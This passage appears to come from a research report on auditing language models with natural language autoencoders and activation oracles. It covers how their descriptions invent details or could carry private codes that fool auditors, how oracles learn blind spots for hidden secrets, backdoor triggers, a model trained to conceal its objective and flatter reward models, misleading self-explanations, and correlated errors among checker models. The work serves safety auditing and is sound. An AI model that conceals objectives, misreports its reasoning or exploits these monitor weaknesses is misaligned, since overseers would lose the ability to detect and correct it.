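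In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, for example by comparing a list to the city's merchant networks. The affection also disappeared. Carthage appeared in 9% of descriptions after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. At the end, 2 of 1,000 descriptions mentioned it, neither with affection, and one of the two was about Carthage College.

In the last and more worrying version, the researchers asked Claude for statements that were related to the text but false. When the text advertised a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. The table compares this NLA with a normal one. A claim is "plausible" here if Claude Opus 4.8 judged it true of the text, with partial credit for claims that are partly right.

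| First examples | Variance explained, before RL | Variance explained, after RL | Plausible claims, before RL | Plausible claims, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

After training, the NLA that started from false statements rebuilt activations almost as well as the normal one, though it made less than a tenth as many plausible claims. Reinforcement learning had removed the remarks about Carthage because they carried no information about the input. False statements that vary with the input can still help the reconstructor, so training puts little pressure on the NLA to drop them.

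The researchers suggest two possible causes. The first is that Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when everything around it was false, and that word may be most of what the reconstructor needs. When they trained an NLA on only the final paragraph of each description, which is about the last word, it still explained 0.67 of the variance. The second is that the falsehoods may follow a pattern. If Claude tends to invent Portuguese fishing villages for texts about textiles, a reconstructor can learn to associate "fishing villages" with textiles.

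Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proved that a reconstruction score can never rule out a pattern of this kind. Take any consistent relabelling σ of texts, such as exchanging "nurse" and "teacher" everywhere. Let the verbalizer write σ(z) in place of z, and let the new reconstructor undo the exchange before doing its usual work:

AR′(σ(z)) = AR(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = AR(z)

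The rebuilt activations and the scores are all unchanged, but an auditor who reads the text literally will now think the nurses are teachers.

Private codes appeared in all five standard runs when Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial stories and marketplace scenes whose contents he knew exactly. There is less evidence of such codes in larger NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their NLAs' descriptions or translated them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. Denamganaï replaced the reconstructor of a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B with one that had never trained with its verbalizer, and the new reconstructor was no worse at identifying true accounts of a conversation. He did find some private conventions in an NLA for Google's Gemma 3. Most false claims in these larger NLAs' descriptions are probably inventions that don't affect the reconstruction.

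Dingeto audited a released Qwen NLA by changing 1,517 specific claims, one at a time. The reconstruction depended noticeably on only about 2% of them. The true share is probably higher because his test is not very sensitive.

The initialization study used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's recipe for that model. Its normal NLA was also much less accurate than Anthropic's best, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger models.

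### How much of a description to believe

About 64% of the claims that Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 made about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of those that named a person or other entity and 24% of those that gave a specific detail. The NLA explained 61% of the variance, less than either NLA in the initialization study, so a better reconstruction score doesn't mean more accurate descriptions.

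Many of the false claims are nearly right. Given a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a particular chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read descriptions for their themes and distrust single details. They give a detail more weight if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring words, because they found that recurring claims are true more often. On average, deleting a true claim also worsens the reconstructor's output more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether any one claim is true.

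Repetition filters out random inventions well, but it would not remove a consistent bias. If the verbalizer associates a surname with irregular work, it may mention irregular work at every word after the name, and the auditor would see a recurring theme.

Lek and colleagues measured higher error rates in four released NLAs for open models. Between 76% and 93% of claims had no support in the source text or contradicted it. One text said that the singer Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. A Qwen description correctly mentioned a person's real name but gave three different wrong names. The percentages may overstate how many claims were false, because a claim with no support in the text can still be correct about the model's own processing.

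The two groups disagree about the effect of training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims stayed about equally common throughout training. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models, their combined measure of unsupported claims and bad writing rose as reconstruction improved, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. The initialization study also found that claims became less plausible. The difference may come from the models, the judges or the amount of training.

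The descriptions became more useful during the same training. Another language model, acting as judge, could pick out the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time when given only a description. Lek and colleagues also tried pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite answers, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". After training, the judge gave the correct answer roughly 3 to 11 times as much probability when given the right description as when given the description of the other text.

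Denamganaï set a harder task and got a less encouraging result. For each of about 95 conversations per model, he had a language model write a short true account and several rivals that changed one or two of its claims. A judge then ranked them using different kinds of evidence. Even with useless evidence, a judge may spot the true account by its style, so he measured this floor by giving the judge evidence from the wrong conversations. The gain is the share of the remaining distance that the right evidence covers:

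gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

If the floor is 0.40 and the score is 0.47, the gain is about 12%. A language-model judge gained that much from reading NLA descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B, and about 25% from those of Gemma 3. The same judge gained between 92% and 100% from reading the conversation itself. An activation oracle's answers gave a gain of 19%. NLA descriptions did work well for matching an account to its conversation, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen. They contain enough to identify a conversation but little that would expose a false detail in an account of it.

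The more important test of an NLA is whether it reveals something that can't be determined from the text, since an auditor who has the loan file can check its contents without an NLA. Denamganaï asked whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, and determined this by running the model again without the hint. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint.

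Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B. Their NLAs' scores stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. For his two models, Denamganaï's probe suggests instead that the activations contained the information and the verbalizer left it out.

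Both groups that retrained NLAs tried to reduce unsupported claims. Lek and colleagues replaced the usual reward with one based on how well the description helps recover the activation from a noisy copy. This lowered the share of unsupported claims from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma and from 81% to 73% for a third model, Apertus. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final phase in which a language model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. This raised accuracy substantially, but using the reward throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. Lek and colleagues think such a reward would also push the verbalizer towards describing the text and away from anything that only the activations contain.

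### Whether an oracle's confidence tracks its accuracy

An auditor who can't trace an answer to its source can still try to estimate how likely it is to be right, but an activation oracle's answer doesn't indicate this. The answer also depends on how the question is worded. Simple rewordings changed an oracle's scores by up to ten percentage points in tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. One of their oracles invented a story about memorable brand names when asked why a model had answered a question about electronic locks the way it did.

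*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* compares five ways of scoring confidence in an oracle's answer, using Taboo models. It tests each method on 6,000 cases for each of four oracles, combining 20 secret words, 100 prompts for the target and 3 questions for the oracle. The AUC here measures how well the confidence scores separate correct answers from wrong ones, and 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

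| Source of the confidence | Accuracy of answers | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probabilities of five labels, "very low" to "very high" | 22–43% | 0.64–0.81 |
| Probability of the answer word | 22–43% | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probabilities of the 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 |

An oracle's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time and was right in 22% of cases. Another was, on average, more confident when it was wrong. Asking the same question 20 times and measuring how often the answers agree works much better. For a model hiding the word "blue", an oracle reported 100% confidence in both a correct and an incorrect answer, but 75% of its samples agreed on the correct one and only 10% on the incorrect one.

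A confidence can rank answers well and still be too high or too low. The *expected calibration error* measures this by sorting the answers into ten bands of confidence and comparing each band's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in band b, and n is the total number of answers. The oracle that always wrote "100" has only one occupied band, so its error is 1 − 0.217 = 0.783. Agreement among samples had errors between 0.06 and 0.18 at the standard randomness setting. Five known secret words were enough to find a better setting.

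The best method gives the oracle a list of candidates and compares their probabilities. It raised accuracy for all four oracles and more than doubled it for two. In free text, the oracles often wrote "secret" or "password" instead of the word itself, although they had enough information to choose it from a list. An auditor with a specific suspicion could have the oracle choose between "race", "income" and "postcode". But someone looking for an unknown objective has no candidates to list and no labelled examples. Agreement among samples can then help them decide which answers to investigate first.

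High agreement among an oracle's repeated answers doesn't show that they came from the target. In the Taboo task, answers with high agreement usually do come from the target, because an oracle that relies on its own knowledge or on the surrounding text will almost always name the wrong word. In a loan audit, however, an oracle that associates a surname with a certain job could give the same answer 20 times out of 20 from that association alone. The shuffled version of PersonaQA would test these confidence measures better, because there the stereotype and the target's knowledge lead to different answers.

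## Experiments with explainers built from the target's own weights

Developers usually build verbalizers from the target or its base model, so an oracle and its target can share an association between a surname and a job. Developers have a good technical reason for building them this way, but researchers disagree about what else a copy inherits.

### Why verbalizers start as copies

The numbers in an activation have no meaning apart from the weights that read them. Suppose one step of a network multiplies its input x by a table of weights P, giving the activation h = Px, and the next step multiplies h by a table Q. For any table R that has an inverse, we can replace P with RP and Q with QR⁻¹:

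(QR⁻¹)(RP)x = QPx

The new network gives every applicant the same score as the original, but its activations are Rh instead of h. R might swap two entries of h, one that tracks income and one that tracks race. A verbalizer trained on the original network would then describe income as race. Real networks include other operations that limit which tables can serve as R, but two models trained separately can still have very different internal codes.

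A copy of the target already has layers that use the target's code. Further training often changes the code only a little, which is why the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues trained on the original models could read copies later fine-tuned to contain secrets. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs also seem to work across fine-tuned versions of a model, but the researchers did not study this carefully.

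An NLA's verbalizer needs some training first even though it starts as a copy of the target, because its first layers have never processed a vector from deep in the target. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used plain copies, the descriptions were nonsense. Training on summaries fixed this and raised the fraction of variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4 before reinforcement learning began. The researchers also make the vector much longer than a typical word vector. They guess that a long vector passes through the early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers that can process it.

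### Reading another family's activations

Li and colleagues also tested an explainer built from a different model than its target. They trained Ministral to answer questions about Llama 3's activations, using the same method (LIT) and the same six kinds of general-knowledge question as in their text-only comparison. At layer 15, the Ministral verbalizer's accuracy ranged from 0.00 to 0.20 depending on the kind of question, while a Llama verbalizer's ranged from 0.30 to 0.83. Averaged over 15 layers, the Llama verbalizer's accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.84.

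Ministral answered most questions correctly when it was given the text, with an accuracy of 0.85 on questions about currencies. It answered none of the currency questions correctly from Llama's activations, so it apparently could not identify the country the text mentioned. Its highest accuracy from the activations was 0.20, on naming an athlete's sport, where there are few possible answers.

Patchscopes doesn't show the same gap, because it did badly with both verbalizers. When Li and colleagues inserted one activation into the verbalizer's first layer, Llama scored at most 0.22 and Ministral at most 0.14. The cross-family result therefore comes from one pair of models and one training method. It shows that this training was not enough for Ministral to learn how Llama encodes information, but other experiments had more success.

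### Whether models explain themselves better

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proposes the *privileged access hypothesis*, which is that a model trained to explain its own computations will do so more accurately than another model trained to explain them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists this among the field's core hypotheses.

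Li, Guo and colleagues trained several explainers to describe directions in the activations of a target model, Llama-3.1-8B. The directions were features from a sparse autoencoder, and the correct descriptions came from a public catalogue. They then tested the explainers on features left out of training, on whole activations from ordinary text, and on the difference between the activations of two similar sentences.

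For the new features, a language model scored how closely each description matched the catalogue. In the other two tests, a second model used the description to predict how strongly each word would activate the direction, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the actual activations. All scores are out of 100.

| Explainer | New features | Whole activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
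| Llama-3.1-8B (same model as the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with a pretrained translation | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

The last row is a lookup that finds the training feature most similar to the new vector and repeats that feature's description, without using a language model. On whole activations, this lookup beat Qwen3-8B and both versions of the 70B model, but not the copy of the target.

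Qwen's score of 70.3 on new features shows that a model from another family can learn to interpret Llama's internal vectors, at least when they resemble those in its training. But Qwen needed far more examples than the Llama copy. With 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of the training set, the copy reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, while Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its own. An auditor with few labelled examples would therefore do much better with a copy.

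The table also suggests that much of the copy's advantage comes from not having to translate the target's vectors, rather than from self-knowledge in any deep sense. Llama-3-8B, an earlier release, explained the target as well as the target's own copy did. The 70B model is much more capable, but its activations are longer lists of numbers, so it needs a linear map to translate the target's vectors into its own format. When this map started from random numbers, the 70B model scored 12.6 on whole activations. The score rose to 33.8 when Li, Guo and colleagues first trained the map to bring the translated vectors close to the 70B model's own activations on the same text.

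In another test, the explainer saw only text. The target, this time Qwen3-8B, answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: B", and the explainer had to predict how the answer would change without the hint. A trained copy of Qwen was exactly right 83.4% of the time, and a trained Llama 58.1%. Without training, Qwen was right only 8.9% of the time, because it almost never predicted that the hint made a difference. The trained copy may do well because it can work out what it would answer itself. It would then be simulating the target, which could produce accurate predictions without reading the target's internal state.

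Models also have an advantage when they explain themselves in ordinary conversation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted what the first model would decide in a similar case, with and without its explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

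NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

Here A is the accuracy of the predictions, and NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the NSG is 25%. The 18 models' explanations had NSGs between 11% and 37%. Explanations written by outside models that had given the same answer were less helpful, even when the outside model was stronger.

Between about 5% and 15% of the self-explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it avoids taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men. In a task about predicting income, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as likely when a person's education was changed, but no more common when their race was changed.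 The result for race is mildly reassuring for the bank's auditor, but these were ordinary released models that had not been trained to hide their use of race.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that results like these fall short of introspection. They examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues in which a model learns from examples to predict labels computed from its own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input's word vectors did at least as well as the model. When the labels were randomised so that they no longer followed the meaning of the text, the model did hardly better than always choosing the more common label. Singh and colleagues accept Binder and colleagues' finding that a model can predict its own behaviour better than an equally informed outsider, but point out that it could do this by simulating itself.

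The distinction matters to an auditor because if a copy explains the target by simulating it, the explanation describes the version that was copied and may be wrong once the bank has trained its model further.

### How an oracle learned to miss a secret

An auditor might therefore want to train an oracle on the bank's current model. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, by Tobias Bersia and Tatiana Gaintseva, describes how this can make the oracle worse at finding what the target hides.

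The targets were copies of Qwen3-8B, each trained to play Taboo with one of five secret words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. "Cooperative" targets gave hints without saying the word. "Strict" targets also learned to refuse attempts to extract it, and refused at least nine out of ten direct demands. For each word and behaviour, one target was trained only on the game and another on an equal mix of game examples and ordinary conversation, giving 20 targets.

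Every oracle was a copy of the original Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on the same texts and questions. The oracles differed only in the source of their training activations, which was the original model for one oracle and a secret-keeping target for each of the others. Bersia and Gaintseva could then compare oracles trained on activations from the original model, from a target with a different secret than the model under test, and from a target with the same secret.

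They tested the oracles on activations from five situations and asked for the secret word each time. The table shows the share of answers that matched the word exactly, averaged over the five words, for cooperative targets trained only on the game.

| What the target was doing | Oracle trained on the original model | Oracle trained on a different secret | Oracle trained on the same secret |
|---|---|---|---|
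| Giving a hint | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| Responding to a demand for the word | 74% | 50% | 18% |
| Responding to a request to think of the word silently | 82% | 51% | 18% |
| Processing a fixed, neutral reply | 68% | 4% | under 1% |
| Answering an unrelated question | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the first three situations, oracles trained on the "moon" model were much worse at reading it than oracles trained on other secrets, although one might expect that training to help. With the neutral reply, both kinds of specially trained oracle failed almost completely, so most of the damage there did not depend on which secret an oracle was trained on.

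The training examples are a likely reason. Every activation came from a model that had "moon" in its training, but the correct answers were about other things, such as the tone of a conversation or the next few words. An oracle can do well on such examples by ignoring "moon" as background.

A target with two secrets, leaf and moon, helps test whether the failure depends on the oracle's training. When this target gave hints, the oracle trained on the original model gave "leaf" an average probability of 0.060. The moon oracle gave it 0.069, but the leaf oracle gave it only 0.011. For "moon", the average was 0.320 from the original oracle, 0.239 from the leaf oracle and 0.143 from the moon oracle. All three oracles read the same activations, so the differences must come from the oracles.

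### Where the word gets lost

The original oracle could usually name the word from a hint, so the target's activations contained enough information to identify it. Bersia and Gaintseva used three methods to find out what happened to that information inside the other oracles.

First they trained probes on the oracles' own activations, near the last layer, to identify which of the five words the target was hiding. The probes were right about 93% of the time for oracles trained on the same or another secret and 94% for the original oracle, compared with 20% for guessing. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because activations from the same ten targets were in both the training and test data. A probe could have learned to recognise each target by some other trace of its training. The paper acknowledges this problem for similar probes on the targets themselves.

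The second method, the *logit lens*, takes an activation from inside a model and applies the step that normally turns the final activation into a score for every token. It shows which tokens would score highest if the model produced its output at that layer. When a cooperative target gave hints, "leaf" had a median rank of 3 among about 152,000 possible tokens near the end of the original oracle. Its rank was 8,788 in the leaf oracle and between 15 and 367 in the four oracles trained on other secrets. The gap between the original and the specially trained oracles was small in the early layers and grew quickly from around the middle of the network.

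The third method gives the most direct evidence because it changes the oracle. Fine-tuning had left the original weights W in place and added a small correction to each layer:

W′ = W + s · BA

B and A are two narrow tables of trained weights, and s is a constant. Setting B to zero in a layer removes the correction and restores the original weights. Bersia and Gaintseva did this for six layers at a time and measured the probability of the secret word.

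Removing the correction from layers 18 to 23, just past the middle, multiplied the probability by 1.5 to 3. For "flag" it rose from 0.25 to about 0.73, close to the original oracle's average of 0.76 for hints. For "leaf" it rose from 0.14 to only 0.29, less than half the original oracle's 0.63. Removing the correction from the first six layers reduced the probability almost to zero, because the oracle needs those changes to read activations. Each result comes from only 20 samples, but removing the correction from layers 18 to 23 raised the probability for all five words.

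An oracle that can name the word after such a change must have had the information beforehand. This suggests that the oracle failed to turn what it had read into an answer, but it does not identify the computation responsible.

An auditor would not have noticed the leaf oracle's blind spot from its confidence. In one set of hints from the leaf target, the leaf oracle was wrong much more often than the original oracle but slightly more confident. It gave its top answer an average probability of 0.86, compared with 0.80 for the original, and gave "leaf" only 0.28, compared with 0.63.

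### How far the result extends

The effect is weaker for less artificial targets. When half of a cooperative target's training was ordinary conversation, the original oracle recovered the exact secret from hints 78% of the time, compared with 73% for oracles trained on a different secret and 66% for oracles trained on the same secret as the target. A bank's model would also learn many things at once, so its secret might be less constantly in the background than "moon" was in the game.

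For strict targets trained only on the game, the three figures were 44%, 39% and 37%. The last gap is too small to show much, and for "wave" the oracle trained on the same secret did better than the others, with 29% against 24%. Even the original oracle had trouble with strict targets. When someone demanded the word and the target had trained only on the game, no oracle recovered it. The good results for cooperative targets may be partly due to the hints themselves, since a model has to use its secret to write a useful clue.

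All of these experiments used one eight-billion-parameter model and five common words. The results still give auditors a reason to keep an oracle trained on the original model, as Karvonen and colleagues did, even if the auditors also train one on the bank's version.

Every oracle began as a copy of the original Qwen, so the oracles acquired the blind spot during their own training and did not inherit a tendency to conceal from the target's weights. This result does not show whether an explainer copied from a secret-keeping model would also keep the secret.

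### What else a copy may inherit

A copy starts with everything its source has learned, including mistakes such as a link between surnames and unstable work. Traits can also pass between models through seemingly unrelated text. In the 2025 paper *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues had a model with a preference for owls write lists of numbers. They removed any list that broke simple formatting rules and trained a second model on the rest. The second model's preference for owls increased, although the lists never mentioned animals. The effect appeared only when both models came from the same base model.

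A short calculation explains why the starting point matters. Suppose teacher and student both start from weights θ, and the teacher's trait shifts its weights slightly, to θ + δ. For an input x, this changes the teacher's output by approximately J(x)δ, where J(x) is a table of how much each output responds to each weight. A student that takes one small training step to imitate this output moves its weights in the direction J(x)ᵀJ(x)δ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's shift is

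δᵀ J(x)ᵀ J(x) δ = ‖J(x)δ‖²

which is never negative. To a first approximation, then, imitating the teacher on any input moves the student towards the teacher or leaves it no further away. A student with different starting weights has a different table J, so the two tables no longer combine into a square and the guarantee disappears.

The result from Cloud and colleagues gives an auditor a reason to be careful about explainers trained on text that the target wrote. If the bank's model wrote the training answers for an oracle built from the same base model, the oracle could pick up some of the target's habits, and nobody would find them by reading the answers. But Cloud and colleagues studied ordinary language models, not explainers. Their result also doesn't explain the blind spots in Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles, because those oracles all learned from the same set of answers, whichever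 target supplied the activations.

### Information that no copy can put into words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also speculate that some information in activations may be in a form that the model can use but cannot express. Their example is a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that makes a model behave differently whenever its input contains a particular trigger. The bank's model might approve any application whose covering letter includes a certain odd phrase. Training can teach the model to react to the phrase without teaching it to say what it is reacting to. A verbalizer that starts as a copy of the model would have the same gap, as would any other copy the auditor used to check it.

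A probe or a sparse autoencoder might still find the trigger, because neither depends on the model's ability to describe its own state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are unsure whether an NLA would detect this kind of information, though they say the problem does not seem to have hindered their own audits.

The closest measured case is Denamganaï's test with hints, in which a probe could detect a hint's influence on an answer but NLA descriptions never mentioned it. Words might still be able to express that influence. After training on examples with known answers, Li, Guo and colleagues' Qwen copy predicted the effect of hints quite well, perhaps by simulation. But the researchers could label thousands of examples, which an auditor who doesn't know that a trigger exists cannot do.

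### The case for an honest copy

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also argue for building verbalizers from the target. If an auditor asks the target what it is doing, the answer depends on the target's honesty. But an NLA's verbalizer is rewarded for accurate reconstruction, so if the target represents an applicant's race and the verbalizer leaves this out, the rebuilt vector will be less accurate and the reward lower. They conclude that verbalizers "may report honestly even if the target model would have been dishonest".

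Their best evidence comes from the audit of the Claude Haiku 3.5 variant, where the NLA began as a copy of a model trained to conceal its objective. If the copy had fully kept this tendency, its descriptions should have concealed the objective too. Instead, they mentioned the flattery of reward models more often as the NLA trained, apart from an unexplained spike about halfway through. Some named the invented Oxford study, even when the prompt was as ordinary as a request for an omelette recipe. None of the NLA's training texts contained the study.

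This shows that a copy of a concealing model can reveal what the model conceals, but the result comes from a single target and depended on the choice of layer. The target had also learned secrecy in conversations with users. Describing a vector is a very different task, so the secrecy may not have carried over to it.

The reward also encourages the verbalizer to report what dominates the activation much more than a small component, even one that determines a loan decision. An NLA can omit a minor detail and lose almost no reward, while mentioning it takes up space in a short description. The reward doesn't rule out private codes either.

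The failure that Bersia and Gaintseva found is consistent with this argument, because activation oracles have no such reward. An oracle learns to give answers that the researchers fixed in advance, and it isn't penalized for leaving out the target's secret if no answer requires it. Bersia and Gaintseva studied oracles trained on a few narrow models, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied NLAs. A more direct test would be to train NLAs on the same Taboo targets. If the argument about rewards is right, an NLA should receive less reward for a description that omits "moon" whenever the word accounts for a noticeable part of the activation, and the blind spot should be smaller or absent.

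## Measurements of how often different models make the same mistakes

An auditor who can't tell whether a description is true may use a second model to check it. Suppose the bank's verbalizer writes "applicant with an irregular employment history", and another model reads the file and agrees. The agreement is useful only if the second model tends to be right where the first is wrong. Researchers have measured how often models make the same mistakes, across hundreds of models, but almost always on questions with known answers rather than on descriptions of another model.

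### Accuracy and correlation

When two checkers judge the same large set of false claims, the rate of false agreement, FA, is the share of claims that both accept. If the first checker accepts a share p₁, the second accepts a share p₂, and they err independently, then FA is p₁p₂.

To allow for dependence, give each checker a variable that is 1 when it accepts a false claim and 0 when it rejects one. Each variable has mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)), and the covariance of the two is FA − p₁p₂. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation ρ, and rearranging gives

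FA = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to separate the effects of accuracy and correlation. If the two checkers accept 10% and 5% of false claims, the share that both accept is 0.5% when their errors are independent and about 2.5% when ρ = 0.3. This share can't exceed 5%, because the better checker accepts no more than that. It reaches 5% at ρ = 0.69, the highest correlation these error rates allow.

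In general, FA must lie between the Fréchet bounds:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ FA ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

The lower bound on shared errors matters for checkers that accept false claims too readily. If two checkers each accept 60% of the false claims in a set, at least 20% of those claims must be accepted by both.

A second opinion is less useful when the two checkers' errors are more correlated. A checker with a 10% error rate exposes 90% of the errors made by one with a 5% error rate if their errors are independent, about half at ρ = 0.3, and none at the upper bound.

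### Wrong answers on multiple-choice tests

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used published answers from 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face and 71 models on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong. The average was 42% on Hugging Face, where random choice among the wrong options would give 13%, and 60% on Helm, where it would give 33%.

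Models can easily agree more often than they would by choosing at random, because many questions have one tempting wrong option that two unrelated people would also pick. But some pairs agreed much more than others. On Hugging Face, the agreement rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture, other things being equal. On Helm, a shared company added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more there. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average had a rate 13.5 points higher than two models of average accuracy.

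Models from different companies can also make nearly identical mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them. An auditor who chose these two models for their independence would have gained little by using the second.

Accurate models agree more often partly because both are right more often. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

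κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the chance that two models give the same answer if each picks an option according to the probabilities it assigns. c_exp is that chance for two independent models that have the same accuracies as the first two and spread their wrong answers evenly. For example, if two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions, c_exp is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or 65.3%. If the models' observed agreement is 75%, κ is 0.28.

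Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model's mistakes with those of other developers' models in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The trend is only a correlation, and the models were much weaker than those of late 2026.

Shared mistakes also distort grading when one model judges another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like its own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Controlling for the models' real accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B,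 even though the Llama model was right 51% of the time on the multiple-choice version of the test and the small Qwen 41%. Kim and colleagues describe one way this happens, which is that a judge relying on its own answer will accept a wrong one whenever it would have made the same mistake.

CAPA can't simply replace ρ in the formula for false agreement, because false agreement depends only on errors on false claims. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) points out that a single agreement figure mixes errors on true and false claims, and that models' errors may be more strongly correlated on one kind of claim than on the other.

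Some very high correlations in this literature arise partly from how they are calculated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 yes-or-no events and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, so the same outcome enters each model's error. Suppose half of all events happen, and two forecasters guess at random, independently of each other, with a standard deviation of 0.27. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.27²), which is also 0.77. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault.

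### Adding more checkers

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families a task close to the auditor's. They had to decide whether one text supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

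n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ̄)

With k = 9 models, n_eff is about 2.2. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some answers counted as errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, n_eff was only 2.7.

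For three or more checkers, pairwise correlations don't determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three checkers each accept half of all false claims, and no two of them have correlated errors. If the third accepts a claim exactly when the first two give the same verdict, all three accept 25% of false claims. If it accepts a claim exactly when the first two differ, they never all accept the same false claim. Chen (2026) proved the general result in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*. In that study, all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted about 2%.

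Agreement among one model's repeated answers doesn't guarantee that they are correct. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 answers to the same question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. On graduate-level science questions where at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Agreement was a much better guide to correctness for activation oracles on the Taboo words, so an auditor can't assume that it works equally well on a new task.

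### Reading activations instead of answers

If two models reach the same wrong answer through different internal processes, probes might share fewer errors than the models' own answers do. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open models from five families (Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J), with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The claims came from five data sets: short factual statements, answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions, yes-or-no questions about a passage, pairs of texts in which the first may imply the second, and film reviews with a claim about their tone. They compared every pair of models on every available data set, for a total of 498 combinations.

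Each model's judgment of a claim is read in two ways. The output reader is the probability the model gives to "Yes" when the prompt asks whether the claim is true. The second reader is a linear probe on the last layer, which comes in two versions. The *mass-mean* probe uses the direction from the average activation for false claims to the average for true ones, and the other probe is fitted by logistic regression.

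Many of the models answer "Yes" far too often, and at their normal threshold two models both accepted 30.2% of false claims. Gorbett and colleagues adjusted each model's threshold so that it accepted as many claims as its probe did, to make the comparison fairer. The table splits false agreement into the two terms of the formula, as percentages of all false claims.

| Reader | Expected if independent | Added by correlation | False agreement |
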